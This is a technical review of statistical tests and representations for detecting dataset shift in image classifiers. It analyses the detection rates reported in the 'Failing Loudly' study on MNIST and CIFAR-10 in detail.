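# Which representation and test combinations detect which dataset shifts: the controlled comparisons

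## Representations, tests and injected shifts

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. For example, a chest X-ray classifier might move to a hospital with a different brand of scanner, or an outbreak might double the number of patients with pneumonia. The model's accuracy may then fall without any error message. Correct labels would reveal the drop, but in deployment they tend to arrive late or never, so early detection has to rely on the inputs alone.

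A common way to detect dataset shift is a statistical two-sample test. The source data are the labelled examples (x, y) used to build the model, and their inputs follow a distribution p. The target data are the unlabelled inputs x′ that arrive later and follow a distribution q. The null hypothesis is that the two input distributions are the same, p(x) = q(x). The test computes a single statistic from the two samples and converts it to a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as large if the null hypothesis holds. The tester chooses a significance level α beforehand and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below α (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016, *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*).

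Testing whether two samples come from the same distribution is a settled problem in statistics when the data is a single column of numbers. But a small photograph has thousands of columns, and general-purpose multivariate tests lose sensitivity as the number of columns grows. It therefore helps to reduce the inputs to a compact representation first and run the test on that. Which representation to pair with which test, and how many target examples the pair needs, are empirical questions, and *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) gave a procedure for answering them.

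The controlled comparisons split an image dataset at random into training, validation and test parts. The training part is used only to fit the representation, and the validation part is left unaltered as the source sample. The test part is altered in a known way, and between 10 and 10,000 examples are drawn from it as the target sample. Both samples are passed through the representation and compared with a test at α = 0.05. The procedure is repeated over five random splits, and the rejections are counted. Keeping the validation part separate from the training part matters because a network is usually more confident on images it was trained on than on new ones, so a test comparing training outputs with test outputs could reject even when no shift has occurred.

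### Kinds of shift

The standard definitions of covariate shift and label shift come from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution of inputs and labels. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation of label to input does not, so q(x, y) = q(x)p(y|x). In label shift, also called prior shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so q(x, y) = q(y)p(x|y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak changes how many patients have the disease but not the symptoms it causes.

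Selection bias changes both the inputs and the class proportions, because some cases are less likely than others to enter the source data. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) gives the example of web surveys, which under-represent people with limited internet access.

The comparisons leave out concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes. If a bank tightened its definition of default overnight, its applicants would look the same as they did the day before. The null hypothesis p(x) = q(x) would still be true, so a test on inputs could not detect the change and should not reject the null.

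Under Lipton and colleagues' definition, label shift also changes the input distribution p(x), though often only slightly. Since p(x) is a mixture of the classes weighted by their proportions, changing the proportions changes p(x) unless the classes look alike. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt write that a detector that compares features is not meant for label shift because the feature distribution stays unchanged, but that reason is incorrect under this definition.

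The injected shifts are cruder than the definitions. Rabanser and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100 (presumably on the usual 0-to-255 pixel scale). They also rotate images by 10, 40 or 90 degrees while moving them sideways and zooming. They make adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's error. Each of these changes is applied to 10%, 50% or 100% of the target examples, a share called the shifted fraction. A knock-out shift instead deletes 10%, 50% or 100% of one class from the target data. Two further shifts combine image changes with either a knock-out or a target sample that contains only the digit or object class 0.

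Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt add several forms of biased sampling for tabular data. One keeps rows with a probability that decreases with distance from the mean, and another mostly drops rows with low feature values. They also classify noise and adversarial changes as covariate shift. This uses the term loosely, because it is hard to say that p(y|x) stays the same for an image obscured by noise.

### What the test runs on

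The baseline uses raw pixel values, without dimensionality reduction. MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, has 784 features per image, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072.

Principal components analysis (PCA) replaces the features with a few uncorrelated weighted sums of them, chosen so that the first captures as much of the variance as possible, the second as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. Rabanser and colleagues keep 32, which on CIFAR-10 retain roughly 80% of the variance. Sparse random projection also forms 32 weighted sums, but draws the weights at random and sets most of them to zero, which saves computation. (The paper's rule for the weights has a slip. It makes a weight non-zero with probability 1/v and sets v = 1/√D for D features, which would give probabilities above one. With v = √D the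 rule works, and about one weight in 28 is non-zero on MNIST.)

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder φ that compresses the input and a decoder ψ that approximately reconstructs it. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖², and the compressed code φ(x) is the representation. The untrained variant keeps the encoder's random initial weights, so it is in effect a non-linear random projection.

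The remaining two representations require no extra computation because they are outputs of the deployed classifier. Black-box shift detection uses either the classifier's softmax probabilities, which are one number per class and sum to one (BBSDs), or only the hard label, the class with the highest probability (BBSDh). In *Failing Loudly*, BBSDs with univariate tests performed best overall.

Lipton and colleagues explained why such outputs can be trusted under label shift. Let C be the matrix whose entries give the probability of each predicted class for each true class. Label shift leaves C unchanged, so if the true class proportions are p(y) in the source data and q(y) in the target data, the predicted proportions are C·p(y) and C·q(y). If C is invertible, the predicted proportions differ exactly when the true proportions differ.

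Even when C is invertible, the predicted proportions can respond weakly to label shift. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt prove that for some label shifts, the change in the predicted proportions equals the change in the true proportions times the smallest eigenvalue of C, which approaches zero as the classifier approaches random guessing. With two classes and a classifier that is right 90% of the time on each, this eigenvalue is 0.8, so a change of ten percentage points in the true proportions changes the predicted proportions by eight. At 60% accuracy the eigenvalue is 0.2, and the same shift changes the predicted proportions by only two points.

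Any dimensionality reduction discards information, so one can always construct a shift that changes the inputs but leaves a given representation unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues concede this but think such shifts are very unlikely unless someone engineers them. They offer no defence against an attacker who does.

### The tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test handles one continuous dimension. Write F(z) for the share of a sample at or below the value z. The statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

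Z = max over z of |F_source(z) − F_target(z)|

A representation with K dimensions yields K such tests and K p-values. With 32 independent dimensions and no shift, rejecting whenever any p-value falls below 0.05 would give a false alarm in about 81% of runs. The Bonferroni correction therefore rejects only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α however the dimensions depend on one another. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) point out in *One or two things we know about concept drift* that per-dimension tests ignore correlations. If two features used to rise together and now move in opposite directions, each one alone may look unchanged.

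Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), for which the usual reference is a 2012 paper by Gretton and colleagues, compares all dimensions at once. It needs a kernel k(a, b), a similarity score for two examples. Rabanser and colleagues use exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), with σ equal to the median distance between points in the pooled data. The estimate is then

MMD² = (average k over pairs of source examples) + (average k over pairs of target examples) − 2 × (average k over source-target pairs)

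If the two samples come from the same distribution, examples are as similar to the other sample as to their own, so the terms cancel, up to chance. An equivalent definition is the largest difference between a function's mean under p and its mean under q, over all functions of bounded norm in the kernel's function space. The function that attains this maximum is called the witness function, and later methods learn it from data.

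The p-value comes from a permutation test. The tester pools the examples, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the statistic, and repeats. With 999 reshuffles, the p-value is below 0.05 if at most 48 of the reshuffled values match or exceed the observed one. The statistic uses every pair of examples, so computation grows with the square of the sample size, and Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD only up to 1,000 target examples.

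Hard labels are categories, and for them the studies use Pearson's chi-squared test. The tester counts predictions in a table with one row for source, one for target and a column for each of the C classes. Each cell has an observed count O and an expected count E, the row total times the column total divided by the grand total. The statistic is

X² = sum over cells of (O − E)²/E

and under the null hypothesis it follows, approximately, a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

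The domain classifier test checks whether a classifier can tell source examples from target examples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab label every source example 0 and every target example 1, shuffle and split the data, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. If p = q, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the number of correct answers among N held-out examples follows a binomial distribution with success probability ½. Lopez-Paz and Oquab test whether accuracy is greater than ½. Rabanser and colleagues, who hold out half the data, test whether it differs from ½ in either direction, which requires a slightly higher accuracy to detect a shift at the same significance level.

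### How large a difference each test needs

Take source and target samples of equal size n. In the large-sample approximation the KS test with Bonferroni rejects when

Z > √(−ln(a/2)/2) × √(2/n), with a = 0.05/K

which gives these thresholds:

| Dimensions K | Example | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a single feature | 0.607 | 0.192 | 0.061 |
| 10 | softmax outputs, ten classes | 0.774 | 0.245 | 0.077 |
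| 32 | PCA, projection, autoencoder | 0.846 | 0.267 | 0.085 |
| 784 | MNIST pixels | 1.018 | 0.322 | 0.102 |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 pixels | 1.083 | 0.342 | 0.108 |

A threshold of 0.245 means that at least one of the ten outputs must have a cut-off with, say, 40% of the source sample below it and about 65% of the target sample. For two normal distributions of equal spread, the means must be about 0.62 standard deviations apart. With 3,072 dimensions, they must be about 0.89 apart. Having 300 times as many dimensions increases the required separation by only 40%, because K enters through the square root of a logarithm. If raw pixels do badly, the correction is therefore at most part of the reason. A shift spread thinly over thousands of pixels may leave no single pixel with a gap of that size.

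With ten examples on each side, the exact test can reject on raw pixels, because two completely separated samples have a p-value of about 0.000011, just under the threshold of 0.05/3,072. The approximate formula behind the n = 10 column wrongly implies that it can't, since it requires a Z above 1, which is the maximum. *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Viehmann, 2021) quotes the statistician Hodges, who found the approximation "highly inaccurate" for samples of between 12 and 18. At the smallest sample sizes, results can therefore depend on which formula the software uses. The required gap also changes when the samples are unequal in size. With K = 32, 100 target examples need a gap of 0.190 against 10,000 source examples, compared with 0.267 against 100.

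If a shift changes only 10% of target examples, the true gap between the two curves cannot exceed 0.1 in any representation, however large the change to each example. With equal source and target samples, the rejection threshold falls to 0.1 only at about n = 600 for K = 10 and about n = 1,170 for K = 3,072. A very large source sample halves both values of n. With smaller samples, the test can reject only if sampling error makes the observed gap larger than the true one. Removing an entire class that makes up a tenth of the data also limits the true gap to 0.1, and removing half of that class limits it to 0.047.

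The chi-squared test combines differences across all classes, so it can reject without a large gap in any one class. With ten classes, it rejects when X² exceeds 16.9. Suppose the classifier is perfect, the source classes are equally common and one of them is missing from the target. If the counts matched their expected proportions exactly, X² would be 10.5 at n = 100 and would reach 16.9 at about n = 161. Real counts vary, so individual runs reject at smaller or larger n.

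A domain classifier that holds out half the pooled data is tested on n examples. The two-sided test rejects the hypothesis of no shift if the classifier labels at least 9 of 10, 61 of 100 or 532 of 1,000 correctly. When only 10% of target examples are shifted, even the best possible classifier has an expected accuracy of 55%, because the other 90% are indistinguishable from source examples. At that accuracy, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula for the power of the one-sided test gives about a 26% chance of rejection with 100 held-out examples and 94% with 1,000.

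That assumes the classifier has already learned the difference from the other half of the data. A flexible classifier can detect more differences but needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that accuracy changes only in discrete steps, so at n = 10, going from 8 correct to 9 lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.11 to 0.02.

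### Detection rate and false-positive rate

The detection rate is the share of runs with a real shift in which the test rejects. Papers also call it power, true positive rate or, in *Failing Loudly*, detection accuracy. The false-positive rate is the share of runs without a shift in which the test rejects.

A detection rate has to be read alongside the false alarm rate, since a detector that always rejects scores 100%. Less extreme cases are easy to miss. Suppose one combination detects 70% of shifts and another 60%, but the first also raises an alarm on 30% of unshifted samples and the second on 5%. The first probably detects more only because it rejects more readily, and with a stricter threshold it might detect fewer shifts than the second. Hinder and colleagues call a detector valid only if, given enough data, its highest alarm rate over all streams without drift is below its lowest alarm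 rate over all streams with drift. This rules out detectors that always raise an alarm and detectors that never do.

Setting α = 0.05 puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but the actual rate is below 0.05 by different amounts for different combinations of representation and test. One reason is that the Bonferroni correction is too strict when dimensions carry overlapping information. For example, a binary classifier's two softmax outputs always sum to one, so testing both is equivalent to running one test, but the correction still divides α by two.

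Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt measured how conservative the Bonferroni cut-off is by running 100 comparisons between random splits of the source data, where any rejection is a false positive. They took the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the new cut-off. For BBSDs on binary datasets it averaged 0.089, against Bonferroni's 0.025. Overlap between the two outputs explains a rise only to 0.05, and ties among a random forest's coarse probabilities may explain some of the rest. Ranking methods at the nominal level therefore puts BBSDs at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it represents the data, because its test rejects too rarely.

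Checking a test's false-positive rate takes many more runs than experimenters usually do. Rabanser and colleagues include a no-shift case, but with only five random splits per setting. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would show no false alarms in five runs 77% of the time, and one with a 20% rate would do so 33% of the time, so five runs without a false alarm barely distinguish the two. Lopez-Paz and Oquab report both false-positive and detection rates. On images of facial expressions, their seven tests rejected in 0.2% to 1.8% of trials when both samples held the same mixture of expressions, and in 58% to 100% when the expressions differed.

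## The Failing Loudly study on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Rabanser and colleagues posted a short version of *Failing Loudly* in 2018 and published the full study at NeurIPS in December 2019. The full study compared fourteen combinations of representation and test on ten injected shifts. On average, KS tests on the classifier's softmax outputs (BBSDs) detected the most shifts. Their lead was clear with 500 and 1,000 target examples but almost disappeared with 10 and 10,000, and another combination did better on some shifts.

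### Design

The training images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 stay the same throughout the study. Each of the five runs randomly splits the other 20,000 images of each dataset into a validation set and a test set. The detector receives 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 images from the test set.

PCA, the random projection and both autoencoders all reduce the data to K = 32 dimensions. According to the 2018 version, Rabanser and colleagues chose this number by counting the principal components needed to retain 80% of the variance and rounding the result. They did not try other values, so a low score for PCA applies only to PCA with 32 components. The autoencoders have three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and one fully connected layer. The label classifier, which supplies BBSDs and BBSDh, is a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers.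 The domain classifier has the same architecture but learns only from the source and target samples.

Six of the ten shifts are Gaussian noise and image transformations, each at three intensities. The transformations rotate the images, move them by 5%, 20% or 40%, and zoom in by 10%, 20% or 40%. The 2018 version describes these as random amounts, so the figures are presumably upper limits, and some images in the "large" condition may hardly move. The other four shifts are adversarial images, a knock-out of class 0, and two mixtures. In one mixture, half of the target images always undergo the medium transformation while the size of the knock-out varies. In the other, the target contains only class 0, and the share of transformed images varies.

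Ten shifts, three shifted fractions and two datasets make 60 configurations. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same count for its partial reproduction. Each configuration was run five times, so the average detection rate for a combination of representation and test at a given sample size is based on 300 runs.

The paper describes each test as a comparison between the validation set of 10,000 source images and n target images, but it does not state whether every test uses all 10,000. The number used affects how large a difference must be for the KS test to detect it. With ten softmax outputs and n = 100, the threshold is 0.174 with 10,000 source images and 0.245 with 100. The knock-out results, discussed below, suggest that the source sample was large.

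### Average detection rates

These are the average detection rates over both datasets and all ten shifts:

| Representation | Test | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| PCA | KS | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Random projection | KS | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
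| Trained autoencoder | KS | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| BBSDs | KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| BBSDh | chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | binomial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| PCA | MMD | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.55 | – |
| Random projection | MMD | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.54 | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |
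| Trained autoencoder | MMD | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.59 | – |
| BBSDs | MMD | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 | – |

Many of these differences are within sampling error. If N runs are independent, a detection rate p has a standard error of at most √(p(1 − p)/N), which is about 0.03 for 300 runs when p is near one half. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.04, or somewhat less if both combinations were tested on the same random splits and tended to succeed and fail on the same ones. At n = 1,000, the five KS combinations other than BBSDs score between 0.54 and 0.56, and the study gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

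The five runs are also not fully independent. They use the same training images and draw their target images from the same pool of 20,000, so at n = 10,000 any two runs share about half of their target images. The spread between runs is therefore a poor measure of how much the rates would change with a new classifier trained on new data.

BBSDs with KS is clearly ahead of the other KS combinations between n = 50 and n = 1,000. Its closest competitor is MMD on the untrained autoencoder, which it leads by 0.04 at n = 100 (about one standard error), 0.12 at n = 500 and 0.09 at n = 1,000. At n = 10, the autoencoder with MMD is ahead, 0.20 to 0.19. At n = 10,000, where there is no MMD result, KS on the untrained autoencoder reaches 0.77 against 0.79 for BBSDs. Rabanser and colleagues write that their two best methods consistently outperformed the others across sample sizes, but for BBSDs the detection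 rates support this only in the middle of the range.

The domain classifier performs poorly with few images, as expected of a large network that must learn to tell source from target using half of a small sample. Its detection rate of 0.01 at n = 10 is below α. With ten held-out examples, random guessing leads the two-sided binomial test to reject only 2% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues say that the domain classifier catches up as the sample grows. It does reach the level of the mid-ranked methods, but its 0.67 at n = 10,000 is still below the 0.72 of KS tests on raw pixels, which require no training.

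The domain classifier and BBSDh both reduce each image to a category, which discards the network's confidence. If rotation lowers a classifier's confidence in a "7" from 99.9% to 70%, the hard label is still "7", so BBSDh cannot detect the change. BBSDs uses the softmax outputs, which keep this information. This probably explains most of the gap between BBSDh (0.46) and BBSDs (0.70) at n = 1,000. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) later found in *AutoML Two-Sample Test* that learned detectors also performed better with a continuous score than with a binary source-or-target decision.

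### What counts as better than chance

Rabanser and colleagues underline detection rates above 0.5 and describe them as better than chance. But the relevant chance level is 5%, because a test at α = 0.05 rejects at most about 5% of the time when there is no shift. A chance level of 50% would apply to a classifier choosing between two equally common classes. A detection rate of 0.5 is still a useful practical threshold, because above it the detector detects the shift more often than it misses it.

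A detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm 5% of the time would detect 5% of shifts. At n = 10, BBSDs with KS detects 19%, which is far above that baseline but well below half. Raw pixels with KS, BBSDh and the domain classifier detect 3%, 3% and 1%, no better than the baseline.

The published tables contain no false-positive rates for the fourteen combinations. The ranking therefore compares them at the same nominal α, and some may reject unshifted samples more often than others.

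### Many univariate tests against one multivariate test

Rabanser and colleagues expected the Bonferroni correction to make the KS tests much less sensitive, and they were surprised that many separate tests did about as well as a single MMD test. Over the six representations they tried with both tests, the mean detection rate at n = 100 is 0.36 for both KS and MMD. At n = 1,000 it is 0.57 for KS and 0.56 for MMD. MMD has a small advantage only in the smallest samples, with 0.16 versus 0.13 at n = 10 and 0.21 versus 0.19 at n = 20.

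With the correction, going from ten dimensions to 3,072 raises the gap that a KS test requires by only about 40% (see the thresholds in the previous section). The injected shifts also tend to change individual dimensions. None of the ten shifts is designed to alter only the correlations between features, a change that separate KS tests would miss.

How KS and MMD compare depends on the representation, though they are about equal on average. On the softmax outputs (BBSDs), KS beats MMD by 0.70 to 0.50 at n = 1,000. MMD beats KS by 0.61 to 0.56 on the untrained autoencoder and by 0.59 to 0.55 on the trained one. Without BBSDs, MMD would be slightly ahead on average, at 0.57 to 0.55. The last three differences are within sampling error, but the one on BBSDs is about five standard errors.

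A likely reason is that a good classifier gives most images a softmax probability close to one for a single class. Suppose it gives clean images 0.9999 and slightly distorted ones 0.99. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, and every clean image scores above every distorted one, so the KS statistic is 1, the largest possible. MMD depends on the distances between softmax outputs. The distortion moves an image's output by roughly 0.01, while the outputs for two confidently classified images from different classes lie about 1.4 apart, so the value of a kernel whose width matches the typical distance barely changes. MMD on softmax outputs can therefore detect a change in class proportions but may miss a general loss of confidence.

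The autoencoder codes have no such concentration at the extremes. A shift may move all 32 numbers a little, and MMD can add up small changes that no single KS test would find significant. Training the autoencoder seems to matter little, since the difference between 0.61 and 0.59 is within sampling error. Training optimizes the network to reconstruct ordinary images, not to be sensitive to unusual ones.

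Failing Loudly does not report whether the kernel tests, which take a lot of computation on large samples, used a smaller source sample than the KS tests. If they did, MMD was at a disadvantage unrelated to the statistic itself.

### Results by type of shift

For the separate shifts, Rabanser and colleagues tabulate only the best KS combination and the best MMD combination:

| Shift | BBSDs + KS, n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Untrained autoencoder + MMD, n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 1,000 |
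|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise (standard deviation 1) | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise (10) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Large noise (100) | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Small image shift | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Medium image shift | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
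| Large image shift | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Knock-out of class 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Medium image shift + knock-out | 0.13 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Only class 0 + medium image shift | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Each rate here appears to come from 30 runs (two datasets, three shifted fractions and five splits), since all but one of the published values are multiples of 1/30 after rounding. The exception, 0.54, is probably a misprint for 0.53, which is 16/30. With 30 runs, the standard error can reach 0.09 for a single rate and 0.13 for the difference between two rates. Some of the published rates fall as the sample grows. For the medium image shift with knock-out, BBSDs detects the shift in 93% of runs at n = 100 and 90%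 at n = 200, a difference of one run.

#### Noise

BBSDs rejects in 3 of 30 runs with small noise, even with 10,000 target images. A test that cannot detect the shift and has a 5% false-positive rate would reject at least three times in 30 runs about 19% of the time, so there is no good evidence that BBSDs detects small noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 is invisible to the eye, and the representation barely changes because a classifier that assigns a digit to the right class with near certainty will usually still do so after the noise is added.

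This may be harmless, because noise that barely changes any of the classifier's outputs cannot cause many new errors. But it is still a missed shift for a user who wants to know whether the camera has deteriorated.

PCA should also be poor at detecting small noise. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every pixel also has a standard deviation of 1 along every principal component, because each component's squared weights sum to one. PCA keeps the components along which the images vary most, where a little extra variation is hardest to notice. It discards the directions in which clean images barely vary, where the noise would stand out.

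Raw pixels keep those directions. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are exactly zero in almost every image. If values cannot fall below zero, noise raises about half of these zeros to a positive number, however small, and the KS statistic for a single background pixel is about 0.5 when all the target images are noisy. Against 10,000 source images, the Bonferroni threshold for 784 pixels falls to 0.5 at about n = 21. This would fit the rise in raw pixels' average rate from 0.03 at n = 10 to 0.15 at n = 20, and it may help explain why raw pixels overtake PCA by n = 10,000. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no constant black border, so this effect would not occur there.

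The paper lists medium noise as both easy and hard to detect in the same sentence. It is hard to detect, since BBSDs reaches a detection rate of 0.13 at n = 100 and 0.37 at n = 10,000. The medium image shift appears in neither list, but its rate of 0.67 at n = 100 suggests it belongs with the easy shifts. Someone probably typed the abbreviation for noise instead of the one for images.

Large noise is the clearest case in which BBSDs is not the best choice. With ten target images, MMD on the untrained autoencoder detects it in half of the runs and BBSDs in a sixth, a difference of nearly three standard errors. The autoencoder also detects it more often at every larger sample size up to 1,000. Its random filters pass the noise on to all 32 numbers of the code, and MMD combines the evidence from all of them. A classifier can still give a confident answer on a very noisy image, and its softmax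 outputs then look more ordinary than the image does.

#### Image transformations and adversarial images

BBSDs detects large image shifts in 50% of runs at n = 20 and 70% at n = 50. A digit rotated by up to 90 degrees and moved across the frame no longer resembles the training images, so the classifier spreads its probabilities over several classes or favors wrong ones. BBSDs detects small image shifts in only 23% of runs at n = 50. People write digits at different angles, so a classifier has to learn to ignore a tilt of a few degrees, and the better it does this, the less its outputs change when the shift is small.

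Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that BBSDs works here at all, since Lipton and colleagues' guarantee covers only label shift. The method can still work outside that guarantee, because a classifier's outputs can respond to many changes in an image that have nothing to do with class proportions. When Rabanser and colleagues looked more closely at the medium image shift on MNIST, they found that BBSDs was the quickest method at every fraction of shifted images, and that the classifier's accuracy fell further as they altered more images.

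BBSDs has its largest advantage at n = 1,000 on adversarial images, with 0.83 against 0.40 for the autoencoder with random weights. The attack is designed to raise a classifier's error, so small changes to the image tend to change the classifier's outputs a lot. The autoencoder has no particular sensitivity to the direction of those changes. The attack was not designed to avoid the detector, so this result does not show that BBSDs would detect one that was.

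#### Knock-outs

BBSDs detects only 7% of knock-outs at n = 200 because the shift is small. The method uses a classifier's softmax outputs, which are a nearly ideal representation for detecting knock-outs because they retain the class and discard most other information. One can calculate almost exactly how large a sample should be needed to detect the shift.

If the classifier is nearly perfect and class 0 makes up a tenth of the data, the gaps from the previous section apply to the output for class 0. The gap is 0.10 when the whole class is removed, 0.047 when half of it is removed, and 0.009 when a tenth of it is removed. With 10,000 source images, the KS threshold for ten outputs is 0.124 at n = 200, 0.079 at n = 500, 0.057 at n = 1,000 and 0.024 at n = 10,000. Complete removal should therefore go undetected at n = 200 and become detectable by n = 500. Removing half the class should be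 detected occasionally at n = 1,000 and reliably at n = 10,000. Removing a tenth should go undetected at all four sample sizes.

Each of the three cases makes up a third of the runs, so the detection rate should be about 0 at n = 200, 0.33 at n = 500, slightly above that at n = 1,000, and 0.67 at n = 10,000. The published rates are 0.07, 0.33, 0.40 and 0.70.

This close match is also the best evidence of the source sample's size. If each test had used equal numbers of source and target images, the threshold at n = 500 would have been 0.109, slightly more than the gap from removing the entire class. About three quarters of those runs would have missed the shift, and the overall detection rate would have been closer to 0.1 than to 0.33. The KS tests must therefore have used considerably more source images than target images, as the paper describes.

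The calculation implies that at n = 1,000 a missing class will almost certainly trigger an alarm, while a class that has lost a tenth of its members almost certainly will not. A knock-out rate of 0.40 at that sample size is therefore not a 40% chance of noticing a missing class.

#### The two mixtures

Both mixtures are easy to detect, but mixing has little to do with it. When the target contains only class 0, the share of that class rises from 10% to 100%, a change that would be obvious in almost any deployed system without a statistical test. BBSDs detects the shift in every run at n = 20.

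The other mixture always transforms half of the images. BBSDs detects it in 87% of runs at n = 50, compared with 60% for the medium image shift alone. The knock-out probably contributes little to this difference, since it is nearly undetectable by itself at n = 50. The 60% is an average that includes runs with only a tenth of the images transformed. If the shift was rarely detected in those runs, it must have been detected about 90% of the time in the runs with half or all of the images transformed, which is close to the mixture's 87%.

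### Shifted fraction and intensity

The shifted fraction has a large effect. For BBSDs with KS, the average detection rates are:

| Shifted fraction | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The figures for 10% are too favourable because in two of the ten shifts, the mixtures, the fraction describes only the part that varies, on top of a large change that is always present. At n = 100, BBSDs detects the mixtures in nearly every run, which accounts for 18 to 20 of the 25 detections in the 100 runs at this fraction. That would leave about five to seven detections in the 80 runs of the other eight shifts. This count is rough because the published tables do not agree exactly, but it is not far above the number of false alarms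 that α permits. At n = 1,000, the same subtraction leaves about 34 detections in 80 runs.

Part of this is unavoidable for a KS test. When a tenth of the images change, the gap between the source and target cumulative distributions can't exceed 0.1, and with ten outputs and 10,000 source images, the detection threshold falls to 0.1 only at about n = 310. The effect is visible for large image shifts, where BBSDs detects 70% at both n = 50 and n = 100, then 77% at n = 200, 87% at n = 500 and 97% at n = 1,000. Detection would level off near two thirds, as it does here, if 50 images were enough to detect the shift when 50% or 100% of images change, but several hundred were needed when 10% change.

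Rabanser and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that outlier detection may work better when only 10% of the examples are anomalous. An outlier detector scores each image separately, so a badly corrupted image stands out no matter how many normal ones surround it. The suggestion is plausible for large noise, but outlier detection would not help with a knock-out, in which every remaining image is normal.

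Failing Loudly also sorts the shifts into small, medium and large. At n = 100, BBSDs detects 14% of small shifts, 38% of medium ones and 82% of large ones. Its detection rate passes 50% at n = 20 for large shifts, n = 500 for medium ones and n = 10,000 for small ones. Stronger shifts are easier to detect within the noise family and within the image family, but the labels are a poor guide to detectability across families. At n = 1,000, the detection rate is 70% for small image shifts and 23% for medium noise shifts. The small group also includes the knock-out shift, even when it removes an entire class, and the large group includes both mixtures. The difference in detection rates between large and small shifts is therefore partly a result of how the shifts were grouped. The average over all ten shifts also depends on which shifts were chosen, and a different selection could change the ranking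 of methods.

The tables are also inconsistent about the strongest competitor to BBSDs, MMD on the untrained autoencoder. At n = 50, its average detection rate is 0.40 in the comparison of combinations, but its rates average 0.33 across the ten separate shifts and 0.35 across the three shifted fractions. At n = 1,000, all three averages are 0.61. The paper does not explain the discrepancy at n = 50, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

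### Peer review and changes since 2018

NeurIPS accepted Failing Loudly as a poster. The meta-reviewer's main argument against acceptance was the lack of comparison with approaches not based on two-sample tests, and the meta-reviewer asked for such a comparison in the final version if possible. The published tables contain only two-sample tests, so the study can rank its fourteen methods but cannot show whether other approaches work better. This matters most when only a small fraction of the data is shifted, a case for which Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection as an alternative.

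One reviewer of "Failing Loudly" found it odd to average over MNIST and CIFAR-10. The objection is a good one, because a rate of 0.50 could mean that a combination detects a shift half of the time on both datasets, or always on one and never on the other. The black borders of MNIST images suggest that raw pixels could behave in the second way. Another reviewer asked how the "detection accuracy" was obtained. That term can easily mislead, because it suggests a measure that also counts correct decisions on unshifted data.

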